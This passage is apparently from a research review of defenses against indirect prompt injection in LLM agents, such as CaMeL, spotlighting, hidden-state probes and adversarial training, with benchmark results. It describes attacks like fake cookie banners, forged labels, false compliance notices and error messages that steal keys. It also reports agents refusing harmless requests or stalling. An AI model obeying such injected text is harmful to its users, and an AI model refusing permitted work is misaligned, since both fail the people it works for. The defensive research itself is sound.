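|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks without refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
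| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most failures occurred because the planner committed to a program before it saw any data, and the data then required a step that the program did not contain. The planner also has to know the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added the format to every tool description. Stronger models write better programs and lose less performance.

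Stronger models also benefit less from CaMeL on these tests. GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 injections even without CaMeL, so adding it lowered the model's score by 13 percentage points without preventing any attacks. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on attacks outside the benchmark.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a refusal may come after a long and expensive run. Because the whole program is available in advance, CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, can check it before any tool runs. It translates the program into a model of all its possible paths and checks them. If a path breaks a rule, such as one requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

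### When the page decides the next step

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user tasks by how much they depend on outside text. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything. "Pay the bill in this file" specifies the action, but the agent has to get the amount and the payee from the file. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list", with a link to the list, doesn't even specify the action. CaMeL can plan the first two but not the third, because its planner would have to write a program for tasks that it isn't allowed to read.

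CaMeL is secure because outside text cannot add an action, but in an open-ended task the user wants outside text to add actions. A better planner cannot remove this conflict. If Bob's email asked for the latest sales figures to go with the report, a helpful assistant would fetch them, but an attacker's request for the bank correspondence has the same form.

AgentDojo barely tests this, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life that all require such changes. Each task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Without a defense, agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 52% to 60% of the tasks. With CaMeL, they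 completed none, and no attacks succeeded either. With DRIFT, a defense that also plans in advance but can revise the plan, they completed 30% to 37%. Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the agents could not get past a restriction by getting human approval.

One response is to plan for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a program with many checks, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and a branch for each answer. A quarantined model looks at the screen to answer each check, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The programs averaged 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

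They tested this on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, the isolated version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because someone would have to work out which of the five plans was right, and a failed attempt may already have changed something. In OSWorld, the user's request sets the goal and the uncertainty is mostly about what the screen will look like, so the result doesn't show that advance planning can handle a to-do list.

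More branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent followed its plan, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Policies help little here because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning. Two cross-checks, one against the page's code and one by a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

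Another response is to let the planner read the text and restrict what it can do afterward. Microsoft's FIDES calls its planner again at every step and hides outside text in variables. The planner can open a variable, but its context then counts as untrusted, and policies block consequential actions unless a person approves them. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, a version of FIDES completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. However, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

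Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to such systems. Many undefended agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, yet benchmarks let them act freely. A fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, is given the policies. Before reading a document, it can ask the user to endorse all of it, so for an email listing ten chores, the user approves once instead of ten times. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals.

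Endorsement, however, relies on the user to detect attacks. If the email contains a hidden eleventh instruction, one careless click makes it trusted along with the other ten. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would say yes, so their figures don't show how often people would endorse a poisoned document.

A designer can also accept the restriction and build an agent with a narrower job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) covers ten applications, from a simple operating-system assistant to software engineering agents, and discusses how to structure each one so that it is restricted but still useful. An agent that only files invoices never needs an email to decide what to do next, so not reading emails barely limits it.

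## How well do labels and warnings work without special training?

CaMeL fails some tasks because its planner cannot read the material it is working on. Labeling avoids this problem because the model reads everything, but a label only helps if the model takes it into account. Developers can train models to do this, but most of the experiments below add labels without further training, which a company can do on its own by editing a prompt.

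### Delimiters and reminders

The simplest source mark is a pair of delimiters, symbols that show where outside text begins and ends. *RAISED* (2026) describes AgentDojo's version, in which a program wraps every tool response in double angle brackets and the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow any instructions between them. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after every tool response so that the model reads it last, but each repetition makes the context longer.

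A reminder is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model not to follow instructions in outside text. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2023) combined reminders with two ways of clarifying the boundary between outside text and the user's request. The first put the outside text in an earlier turn of the conversation and the request in the latest one, which cut attack success on GPT-4 from 31.0% to 20.6%. The second added worked examples of answers that ignore planted instructions, which cut it to 24.1%. When they removed one component at a time on GPT-3.5, losing the clearer boundary weakened the defense more than losing the reminder.

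The averages combine tasks with very different results. Moving the outside text to an earlier turn cut GPT-4's rate from 28.6% to 1.0% for questions about code, but only from 27.9% to 25.9% for questions about news articles. Yi and colleagues suggest that strong models make better use of reminders when the outside text is short. One of the four models, Vicuna-13B, did slightly worse with worked examples, following 16.6% of injections with them and 15.3% without.

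*BASIS* (2026) points out that these methods also give no signal when they fail. A detector that flags an email can alert someone, but a source mark looks the same on a harmless email as on one that has just taken over the agent.

### Three forms of spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three methods for marking outside text more thoroughly. Each changes how the text looks, explains the change in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the text. The table shows how each method changes the sentence "The delivery moved to Friday" and how often attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized documents. Without a defense, roughly 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded.

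| Method | What the model receives | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `«The delivery moved to Friday.»` | About half the undefended rate |
| Datamarking | `The^delivery^moved^to^Friday.` | 3.1% |
| Encoding (base64) | `VGhlIGRlbGl2ZXJ5IG1vdmVkIHRvIEZyaWRheS4=` | 0.0% |

Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so even a sentence from the middle of a long document carries the mark. Encoding turns the text into a string that looks nothing like an instruction until the model decodes it. A reminder without any mark made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

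Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests, but encoding reduced it a lot because the model made mistakes while decoding. GPT-4 handled most encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended datamarking as a minimum and encoding only for the most capable models.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and every attack was a variation on one blunt command to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. An attack counted as a success only if the keyword replaced the answer. In *MetaPI*, an attacker model refined each injection against the defense, and 20% to 38% of attacks got past spotlighting, depending on the benchmark.

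### Forged labels

A forged label is attacker text that imitates a mark, a warning or a system message. Fixed delimiters are easy to forge. An attacker who knows which symbol ends the outside text can write it in the middle of an email, and everything after it appears to come from the developer. For this reason, Hines and colleagues advise against using plain delimiting in practice. They compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as voices, so people who learned to imitate the tones could make free long-distance calls.

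One solution is to generate a new random mark for every request. If the mark has k characters, each drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. With five characters drawn from a set of 20, that is 1 in 3.2 million. Stealing the system prompt doesn't help much either, because the next request uses a different mark.

Datamarking and encoding have their own weaknesses. If the special character only replaces spaces, an attack written without spaces carries no marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting the marks at random positions. A simple cipher such as ROT13, which shifts every letter by 13 places, is a poor encoding because an attacker can write gibberish that the cipher turns into a readable instruction. The paper recommends base64 because an attacker supposedly cannot control its output this way.

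JSON encoding needs no secret, because the backslashes it puts before quotation marks work even if the attacker knows the format. A JSON parser will always find the right boundary, but a language model doesn't run a parser. It processes the backslashes as more tokens, so the encoding marks the boundary clearly and is hard to forge, but it doesn't force the model to respect that boundary.

Neither random marks nor JSON can stop text inside the boundary from imitating someone else. Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role tags, which suggests that such imitation can work even when the tags are correct. The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* handles the most obvious cases by deleting fake role headings and replacing fake conversation turns with a placeholder. The system also trusts only the user's first message, so a later forged user turn cannot authorize anything.

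Attackers can forge warnings too. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false notices of an urgent compliance hold in documents and notes that an agent would read, to make it refuse legitimate work. The table shows how often agents failed a task with the false notice after completing the same task without it, across 51 pairs of tasks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
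|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling the agents to be careful made the attack much more effective. Gemini 3 Flash went from the most resistant model under an ordinary prompt to the least resistant under a cautious one, although it completed 96% of the tasks that contained no false notice under both prompts. Some of the increase in attack success against GPT-5.4 may reflect ordinary failures, because the cautious prompt also lowered its completion rate on tasks with no false notice from 88% to 71%.

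How a risk is worded may matter as much as the risk itself. In seven document tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped every time a legal hold appeared as an explicit warning, and never when the text presented the same hold as plain facts. The difference did not appear in publishing tasks, so it may depend on the setting.

Xiao also tested a remedy that combined source tags with an instruction to check any claimed risk against official records or the underlying content before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false notices, agents completed 73% to 100% of the tasks with this remedy, compared with 13% to 33% with the cautious prompt. Falsifying the source tags changed little, apparently because the agents also checked the records. The remedy relies on records that the attacker cannot edit.

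### A general warning and a detailed policy

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested labels in a setting where the agent cannot ignore outside text. A coding agent has to fix a failing test that calls a service run by another team. The attacker controls that service and puts instructions in its error messages. The ten attacks include stealing an API key, deleting the agent's own history and trapping it in a loop of 100 retries.

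Fu and colleagues tried two additions to the system prompt. One was a general warning that command outputs and error messages may contain misleading or unsafe instructions. It is a reminder, since it applies to everything and needs no detector. The other was a detailed security policy that forbids, among other things, reading secrets, sending local data elsewhere, changing permissions and retrying a prescribed number of times. To measure the effect on legitimate work, they paired each attack with a harmless request for a similar action, such as installing a package the project needs.

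| Addition to the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeed | Harmless requests completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeed | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | not reported | 84.7% | not reported |
| General warning | 94.7% | 100% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed policy | 6.0% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The figures without an addition come from the paper's main experiment on a Python project. Across four programming languages, they average 95.8% and 86.3%. The general warning therefore barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5.

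It appears to have helped GPT-5.4-mini, but more than four fifths of the improvement came from two of the ten attacks. The model stopped falling into the retry loop and stopped installing the attacker's package. It also stopped installing packages for harmless requests, so in that case it wasn't distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

The detailed policy worked best when the attack had a distinctive feature. Both models refused to make 100 retries but still rebuilt a cache once when a harmless request called for it. The policy worked badly when the same action could be harmless or malicious. Neither model would add the team's own deployment key, because the policy forbids adding keys. GPT-5.4-mini deleted its own history in 53% of the attacks but never completed the harmless request to delete old cache files.

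How often the models obeyed injected instructions depended partly on where the instructions appeared. Fu and colleagues took three of the attacks and placed identical text in a documentation file, in a log and in the error message that followed the agent's own action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the text 2.2% of the time in the documentation file, 57.8% in the log and 97.8% in the error message. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4-mini were 8.9%, 35.6% and 93.3%. An agent that is debugging relies on error messages to decide what to do next.

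The attack texts also contain a forged label, a statement that the message comes from the test system and is not an external instruction. But even a truthful source label might not have been enough, because the message did come from the service, and a service is allowed to report its own errors. It has no authority over another team's keys and files. A useful label would therefore have to record both where the text came from and what that source may influence, and Fu and colleagues suggest that software should enforce those limits when the agent acts.

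### Agents that learn from their users

A label that works at first may stop working as the agent changes. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, a personal agent, with add-ons that let it learn from user feedback. One version used reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights. The other left the weights unchanged and had a second model write lessons from past conversations and insert them into the agent's prompt.

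During the learning phase, a simulated user repeatedly asked the agent to read a file and carry out the task described in it, and praised it for doing so. There was no attacker and the requests were legitimate. In the test phase, the user only asked what a new file said, but the file contained a similar task from someone else. On one set of 40 test files, the agents running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B behaved as follows:

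| Agent | Injections followed without delimiters | With delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0% | 0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 37.5% |
| After learning written lessons | 97.5% | 47.5% |

This was one of the worst cases. Across all the models and tasks in the study, learning raised the average attack success rate by 3 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and learning method.

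The usual spotlighting instruction tells the model not to act on anything between the marks, which would also have stopped the agents from acting on files when the user wanted them to. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed tasks that the user had explicitly requested. With this wording, delimiting more than halved the number of successful attacks, and both trained agents still completed every authorized task.

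The agents' replies suggest why delimiters didn't help more. Agents that resisted explained that the instruction came from the file and asked whether the user wanted it done, while those that failed reported that they had created a file "as requested". The agents had learned to do tasks they found in files, and marking a task as coming from a file didn't always correct that. Wang and colleagues had expected delimiters to undo almost all of the damage in the agent with written lessons, because its underlying model had not changed.

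Different feedback worked better in a separate experiment with written lessons. Attacks succeeded 35.0% of the time when the agent's training included ordinary requests to read files that contained no task. The rate fell to 5.8% when those files contained a task and the user praised the agent for leaving it alone.

The same study shows that forging a label can weaken an attack. The agent with written lessons followed none of the injections written as fake system messages, but it followed at least 80% of those phrased as commands, to-do lists or conditional requests, so an attacker who asks for a routine task doesn't need to impersonate anyone. The agent trained by reinforcement learning did follow 55% of the fake system messages.

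### Anthropic's guidance combines marks and removal

Anthropic's developer guide combines the source marks described earlier with removing text that looks hostile. The system prompt also states that outside content is untrusted and can never override the user's request. If the content seems to contain instructions for the model, the model should tell the user about them instead of following them.

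Before the model reads a tool result, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks it for instructions that try to redirect the assistant. If it finds any, the guide tells developers to return an error or a stripped summary instead of the original, and to consider telling the user. For the supplier's email, an error would hide the invoice amount and delivery date, while a good summary would keep both. The model that writes the summary has to read the hostile sentence, so it should have no tools, like Willison's quarantined model.

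Anthropic does not always remove adversarial text. Claude Code leaves the text in place and adds a warning. When Claude operates a computer through its screen, classifiers check the screenshots for injections and steer the model to ask the user for confirmation before it acts.

The guide also warns developers not to put their own instructions in tool results. Anthropic trains Claude to be skeptical of instructions in tool results, so the model may ignore a genuine one or report it as an attack. The guide recommends sending the instruction in a user message after the tool result, or in a system message on models that allow one mid-conversation. The same advice makes sense for a safety layer's warnings. If real warnings appeared inside tool results, an attacker could imitate them, as Xiao's false compliance notices did, and a model that learned to distrust the imitations might ignore the real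 ones too.

### Has anyone compared warnings with removal directly?

No published study appears to have compared deleting flagged text with labeling it, using the same detector and the same attacks. A simple experiment would run one detector on a set of attacks, delete the flagged text in one condition, add a warning to it in the other, and measure how often the attacks succeed and how often the model completes its task in each.

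Some studies test part of this question. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes a test of an assistant that reads security logs. One condition tags the log fields and another adds a keyword filter, but no condition warns the assistant about particular text. *AgentVisor* (2026) compares two responses to a detected attack, neither of which is a warning. Under prompt injection, the system completed 13% of user tasks when it simply blocked and 67% when it removed the attacker's task and continued.

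The closest comparison comes from *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues, 2026). A skill is a document that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of work, and people can download skills from public marketplaces. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code on 139 test cases, using skills that contained malicious instructions.

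| Defense | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| General policy with 48 rules | 26.6% | 81.0% |
| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | 83.0% |
| Second model filters files when the agent opens them | 12.9% | 82.8% |
| Second model rewrites files in advance | 7.2% | 87.0% |

The warning had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers wrote it knowing what each attack would try to do. Even so, it reduced attack success by a factor of only 1.6. In the invented example at the start, a warning had to cut the model's obedience by a factor of about 11 to match strict removal. Filtering did better here, even though the filter had to find the attacks itself.

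This favors removal, but the warning was a line in the system prompt that forbade an action, such as uploading files to an outside server. Unlike a detector's warning, it did not point to the suspicious line or say that someone had planted it. Skills are also an especially hard case for warnings, because the agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them. Filtering also reduced task completion with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 88.0% to 83.8% when the filter ran during the task and to 81.0% when it rewrote the files in advance.

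The detailed policy in *CARI* reduced obedience much further through prompt text alone, by a factor of about 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.5 for GPT-5.4-mini. Because the policy applied to every message, it also prevented many harmless requests from being completed. Adding it only to messages that a detector flags could limit this loss. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 60.7% of those requests instead of all of them, overall completion of harmless requests would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. The detector would still have to recognize an attack that looks like an ordinary error message, and any attack it missed would reach the model without the policy.

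## What does a model do once it recognizes an attack?

A warning is useful only if the model hasn't already noticed the attack, or if the warning changes what the model does next. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, models followed injections on pages they had classified as attacks, so models don't always fail because they missed the attack.

An assistant that reads the supplier's email can recognize that the sentence about the bank correspondence is an attack, decline to forward anything, and tell the user what it found. It can do one of these without the others. For example, it may ignore the instruction only because forwarding mail has nothing to do with writing a summary. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calls this incidental bypass and contrasts it with principled rejection, in which the agent's reasoning identifies the instruction as illegitimate.

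It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent rejected an injected instruction as an attack or ignored it as irrelevant. In the paper's example of principled rejection, an agent running on Claude Haiku read an injected instruction to expand someone's permissions, did not act on it, and reported that its audit was complete. It never mentioned the instruction, so it may have ignored it as irrelevant. The difference matters because an agent that ignores only irrelevant instructions may obey one that fits its task.

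### What a model's internal states reveal

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabaszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reported that ordinary language models recognize unsafe prompts but may answer them anyway. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it reads. The classifiers could separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using only the state at the prompt's last token.

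A revised version of this work, *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025), measures how far a prompt's state h lies from the average state μ of harmful prompts, and how far from that of harmless ones:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here Σ describes how much the states normally vary, so a difference counts for less in a direction where all prompts vary a lot. The method makes this comparison in several layers of the model and combines the results. On the open model OLMo 2 7B, it scored 90.2 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. WildGuard, the best dedicated guard model in the comparison, scored 88.9. The method flagged only about 1% of harmless prompts.

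Such classifiers may be learning how harmful prompts are worded rather than what makes them harmful. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained one on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B in *False Sense of Security*. It correctly classified 99.5% of new prompts from the collections it was trained on, but caught only 29% of the harmful prompts in a different collection. They also replaced the harmful words in a set of prompts, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A classifier still flagged 79% of these harmless prompts. When they changed the phrasing as well, it flagged 2%.

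The training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang and Wei's classifiers were each trained on one harmless and one malicious dataset, which can differ in style as well as content. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used a broader set that includes sophisticated jailbreaks. Their method scored about 97 on XSTest, which contains innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The narrowly trained classifiers had false positive rates of 40% to 80% on the same kind of question.

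All of this concerns harmful requests from users. An injection often asks for something harmless in itself, such as sending an email, and is an attack only because of who wrote it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden states of eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, also reveal injections. They trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, using the model's hidden state just before it began its reply. The training data covered eight combinations of AgentDojo environment, attack wording and system prompt. The hardest test used 16 combinations in which all three were new.

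The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen attacked turn higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best probe for each model reached between 0.934 and 0.979, although the researchers picked the layer that did best on the test itself, which slightly inflates the result. Probes on the base versions of two models, which had not been trained as assistants, still reached 0.964 and 0.945. Models apparently learn from ordinary text to represent planted instructions.

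Some injections may be much harder to recognize. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on pairs of professional emails that differ in a single clause, which asserts authority in one version and is neutral in the other. The AUROCs were 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing. A large model's hidden states might distinguish the emails better than these separate detectors did, but AgentDojo's attacks are far more conspicuous than these emails.

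### Recognizing harm without refusing

A probe shows that a classifier can extract the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers studying jailbreaks have found separate internal signals for judging a request harmful and for refusing it, and *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives causal evidence that the two are distinct. Pushing a model's internal state along the "harmfulness" direction made it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the "refusal" direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the request.

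*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) examined how successful jailbreaks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals. Prompts that ask the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Prompts that hide the request in code suppressed both. Prompts that rewrite the request suppressed the harmfulness signal and succeeded even though the refusal signal stayed active, so the two signals don't explain every jailbreak.

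Once the model began to answer, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack. The model continued its harmful answer even though the signal now reflected the harm in that text.

Chua and colleagues' remedy is to train the two signals to appear together. On a harmful prompt, the training loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

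where each p measures how closely the model's state points in that direction and m is the required minimum. The loss is zero only when both signals are strong enough. A matching term applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, for attacks that the model fails to recognize until it has started writing. Other terms teach it to refuse in words and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. Across four kinds of jailbreak, this cut average attack success by a factor of 4.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

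### Noticing an injection and obeying it anyway

Agents show a similar gap. Dong and colleagues read the written reasoning of agents on 634 turns where a probe had detected an injection. In the two main kinds of failure, the agent either never mentioned the risk in its reasoning or recognized it but did not let it affect its next action. When the reasoning contained an effective defense, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

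Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured when an agent decides. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the moment when the agent reads the injection, then let it continue from the same point four or eight times. If every continuation from a given point ends the same way, reading the injection settled the outcome. If they differ, something that happened afterward did. With p as the share of continuations from each point in which the agent obeys, and ȳ as the overall share, the part of the outcome fixed at reading is

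V = Var(p) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

For the small open model Qwen3 8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. On the banking tasks, the agent decided gradually as it reasoned. The fixed share rose from 66% at reading to 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning and 87% after 70%.

Reasoning didn't reliably make agents safer. It lowered attack success from 42% to 32% for Qwen3 8B, but raised it from 62% to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 6% to 51% for a small Nemotron model. Agents that mentioned the injection didn't always resist it, either. In banking cases where agents sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, they discussed the injection early in their reasoning in most of the runs where they obeyed and nearly half of those where they resisted. In one run, for example, the reasoning raised the possibility that the attacker's account number was a typo.

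Jia and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a defense could intervene while the agent is reasoning. Dong and colleagues had already built such a defense, called AGRI. When the probe flags a turn, AGRI writes the opening of the model's reasoning, a short passage about not following injections, and the model continues from there. AGRI stays active for the next three turns. It therefore acts as a warning placed in the model's own reasoning.

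The table gives results for three of the six models, on eight especially difficult combinations of attack, environment and system prompt. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defense | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% / 65.6% | 34.6% / 92.4% | 44.0% / 70.6% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 38.8% / 72.2% | 3.4% / 92.4% | 26.3% / 65.9% |
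| Reminder after every tool result | 18.2% / 68.0% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 15.0% / 66.3% |
| Opening of the reasoning, every turn | 3.6% / 54.3% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 7.0% / 56.0% |
| Opening of the reasoning, flagged turns only (AGRI) | 2.9% / 69.1% | 0.0% / 89.7% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

Limiting the intervention to flagged turns kept almost all of the protection and avoided most of the damage to ordinary tasks. A warning should have this advantage over a general reminder, but the *CARI* and skill experiments could not show it because their additions applied to everything.

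AGRI's results are also better evidence for warnings than those experiments gave. A detector with 90% recall that deleted everything it caught would cut successful attacks tenfold. AGRI did better on four of the six models, but achieved only about a sixfold cut on gpt-oss-20b and a 2.4-fold cut on the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B. Deleting text with the same probe might be even safer, but the probe flags a turn without locating the hostile sentence, so the layer would have to discard the whole tool result. AGRI also needs access to the model's hidden states and control over its reasoning, which companies that rent a model through an ordinary interface usually don't have.

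### Training models to keep instructions and data apart

A developer can also change the model itself. StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts the user's request and the outside data in separate channels, divided by special tokens. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, describe how they reproduced its training data. They took an ordinary set of requests and answers, inserted instructions from other examples into the data, and kept the answer to the original request as the target. The training signal is therefore ordinary imitation:

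L = −log P(answer to the user's request | request, data with injection)

This teaches the model what to write, but never shows it the mistake. SecAlign, a later method by the same group, adds the mistake through preference training. Each example has a preferred answer y⁺, which responds to the user, and a rejected answer y⁻, which responds to the injection. The standard loss for this kind of training, direct preference optimization, is

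L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from the original model, σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

Meta SecAlign builds on this with separate roles for trusted and untrusted input in the model's conversation format. Its training recipe, SecAlign++, takes the preferred answers from the original model, according to *RAISED*, so the model doesn't also learn someone else's style. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 0.95% of cases, compared with 7.59% for the Llama 3.1 model it is based on.

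These methods still mark the boundary with a few tokens, which may lose influence over a long document. Wu and colleagues instead attach the source to every token. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They add a second one for the token's source:

e = E_token[x] + E_source[s]

where x is the token and s is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user, 2 for outside data and 3 for the model's own output. The whole addition takes four learned lists of numbers. The model learns to use them through the same imitation training as in StruQ, with or without examples of attacks.

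Source embeddings resemble datamarking, the spotlighting method that puts a character between words, but an attacker can't forge the source number by typing because the software assigns it. Everything in the supplier's email gets a 2, including a fake system message. In a test where injections try to make the model say "hacked", source embeddings increased the average share of failed attacks by up to 15.75 percentage points. The tests used single-turn conversations with small models, and a model can still ignore a correct source label.

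### Learning from mistakes

Self-reflection fine-tuning, the method that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, trains a model to reason about an attack before it acts. It works as follows:

1. An expert model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes injections that use the tools available to the agent. A program inserts them into records of successfully completed tasks.
2. The agent in training proposes three actions at each step. Some of them follow the injection.
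3. The expert model writes a short reflection. It restates the user's goal, identifies the injection, and explains why the correct action is better than the ones the agent proposed and what those might have caused.
4. The agent learns to produce the reflection C and then the correct action a, given the history H of the task:

L = −log P(C | H) − log P(a | H, C)

The Qwen versions also get an instruction in their system prompt to go through these steps. Wang and colleagues gave the untrained model the same instruction, so the effect of asking a model to recognize attacks can be separated from the effect of training it to do so. The table shows attack success on AgentDojo.

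| Version of Qwen3 8B | All tasks | Banking | Slack | Travel | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.97% | 31.25% | 58.10% | 32.14% | 1.79% |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 14.75% | 36.81% | 54.29% | 9.29% | 3.04% |
| Trained, with the instruction | 1.05% | 4.86% | 1.90% | 0.00% | 0.17% |

Asking the untrained model to name injections helped a lot on travel tasks but hurt on banking and office tasks, and it made little difference overall. The trained model depended on its written reasoning, and attacks on it succeeded 14.33% of the time when reasoning was switched off.

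In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one version of the model on reflections that restated the goal and identified the injection but didn't compare actions. An attacker model trained to beat each version succeeded in 65% of its attacks on this one, compared with 17% for the full method and 59.5% for the untrained model. Training a model to point out injections gave no protection here unless it also learned why following them was the wrong action. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern inside the models they studied. In the three models that best resisted attacks, the probe's signal was most closely aligned with the idea that an injection was influencing the model's own planned response. In most of the others, it was most closely aligned with a description of the suspicious text. This is only a correlation across eight models.

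*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) similarly trains a model to find the instructions in its context, judge whether they conflict with the system prompt, and work out how to respond.

### Behaving as if the attack were absent

Training against injections can make an agent too suspicious of its tools. *RAISED* (October 2026) gives the example of a password change that requires a verification code. The original model fetched the code with its tools and finished the task. A model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code, even though the user had told it to complete everything by itself. Its training had often punished it for following directions in tool outputs and seldom rewarded it for following legitimate ones.

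*RAISED* avoids teaching a new behavior. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks, many of which require acting on guidance from a tool, and solves them. It then writes injections for the tool outputs. A second copy, the student, sees the task either with or without the injection and learns to predict what the frozen copy wrote when there was none. At each token i, the loss measures how far the student's predictions p are from the frozen copy's predictions q:

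L = Σ KL( qᵢ ‖ p(· | history, with or without the injection) )

The ideal student would act on the attacked email exactly as the original model acts on the clean one. Perfectly removing the attack would give the same result, but the student would need no detector and could still read all of the text. The following results are for Google's open model Gemma 4 12B on AgentDojo.

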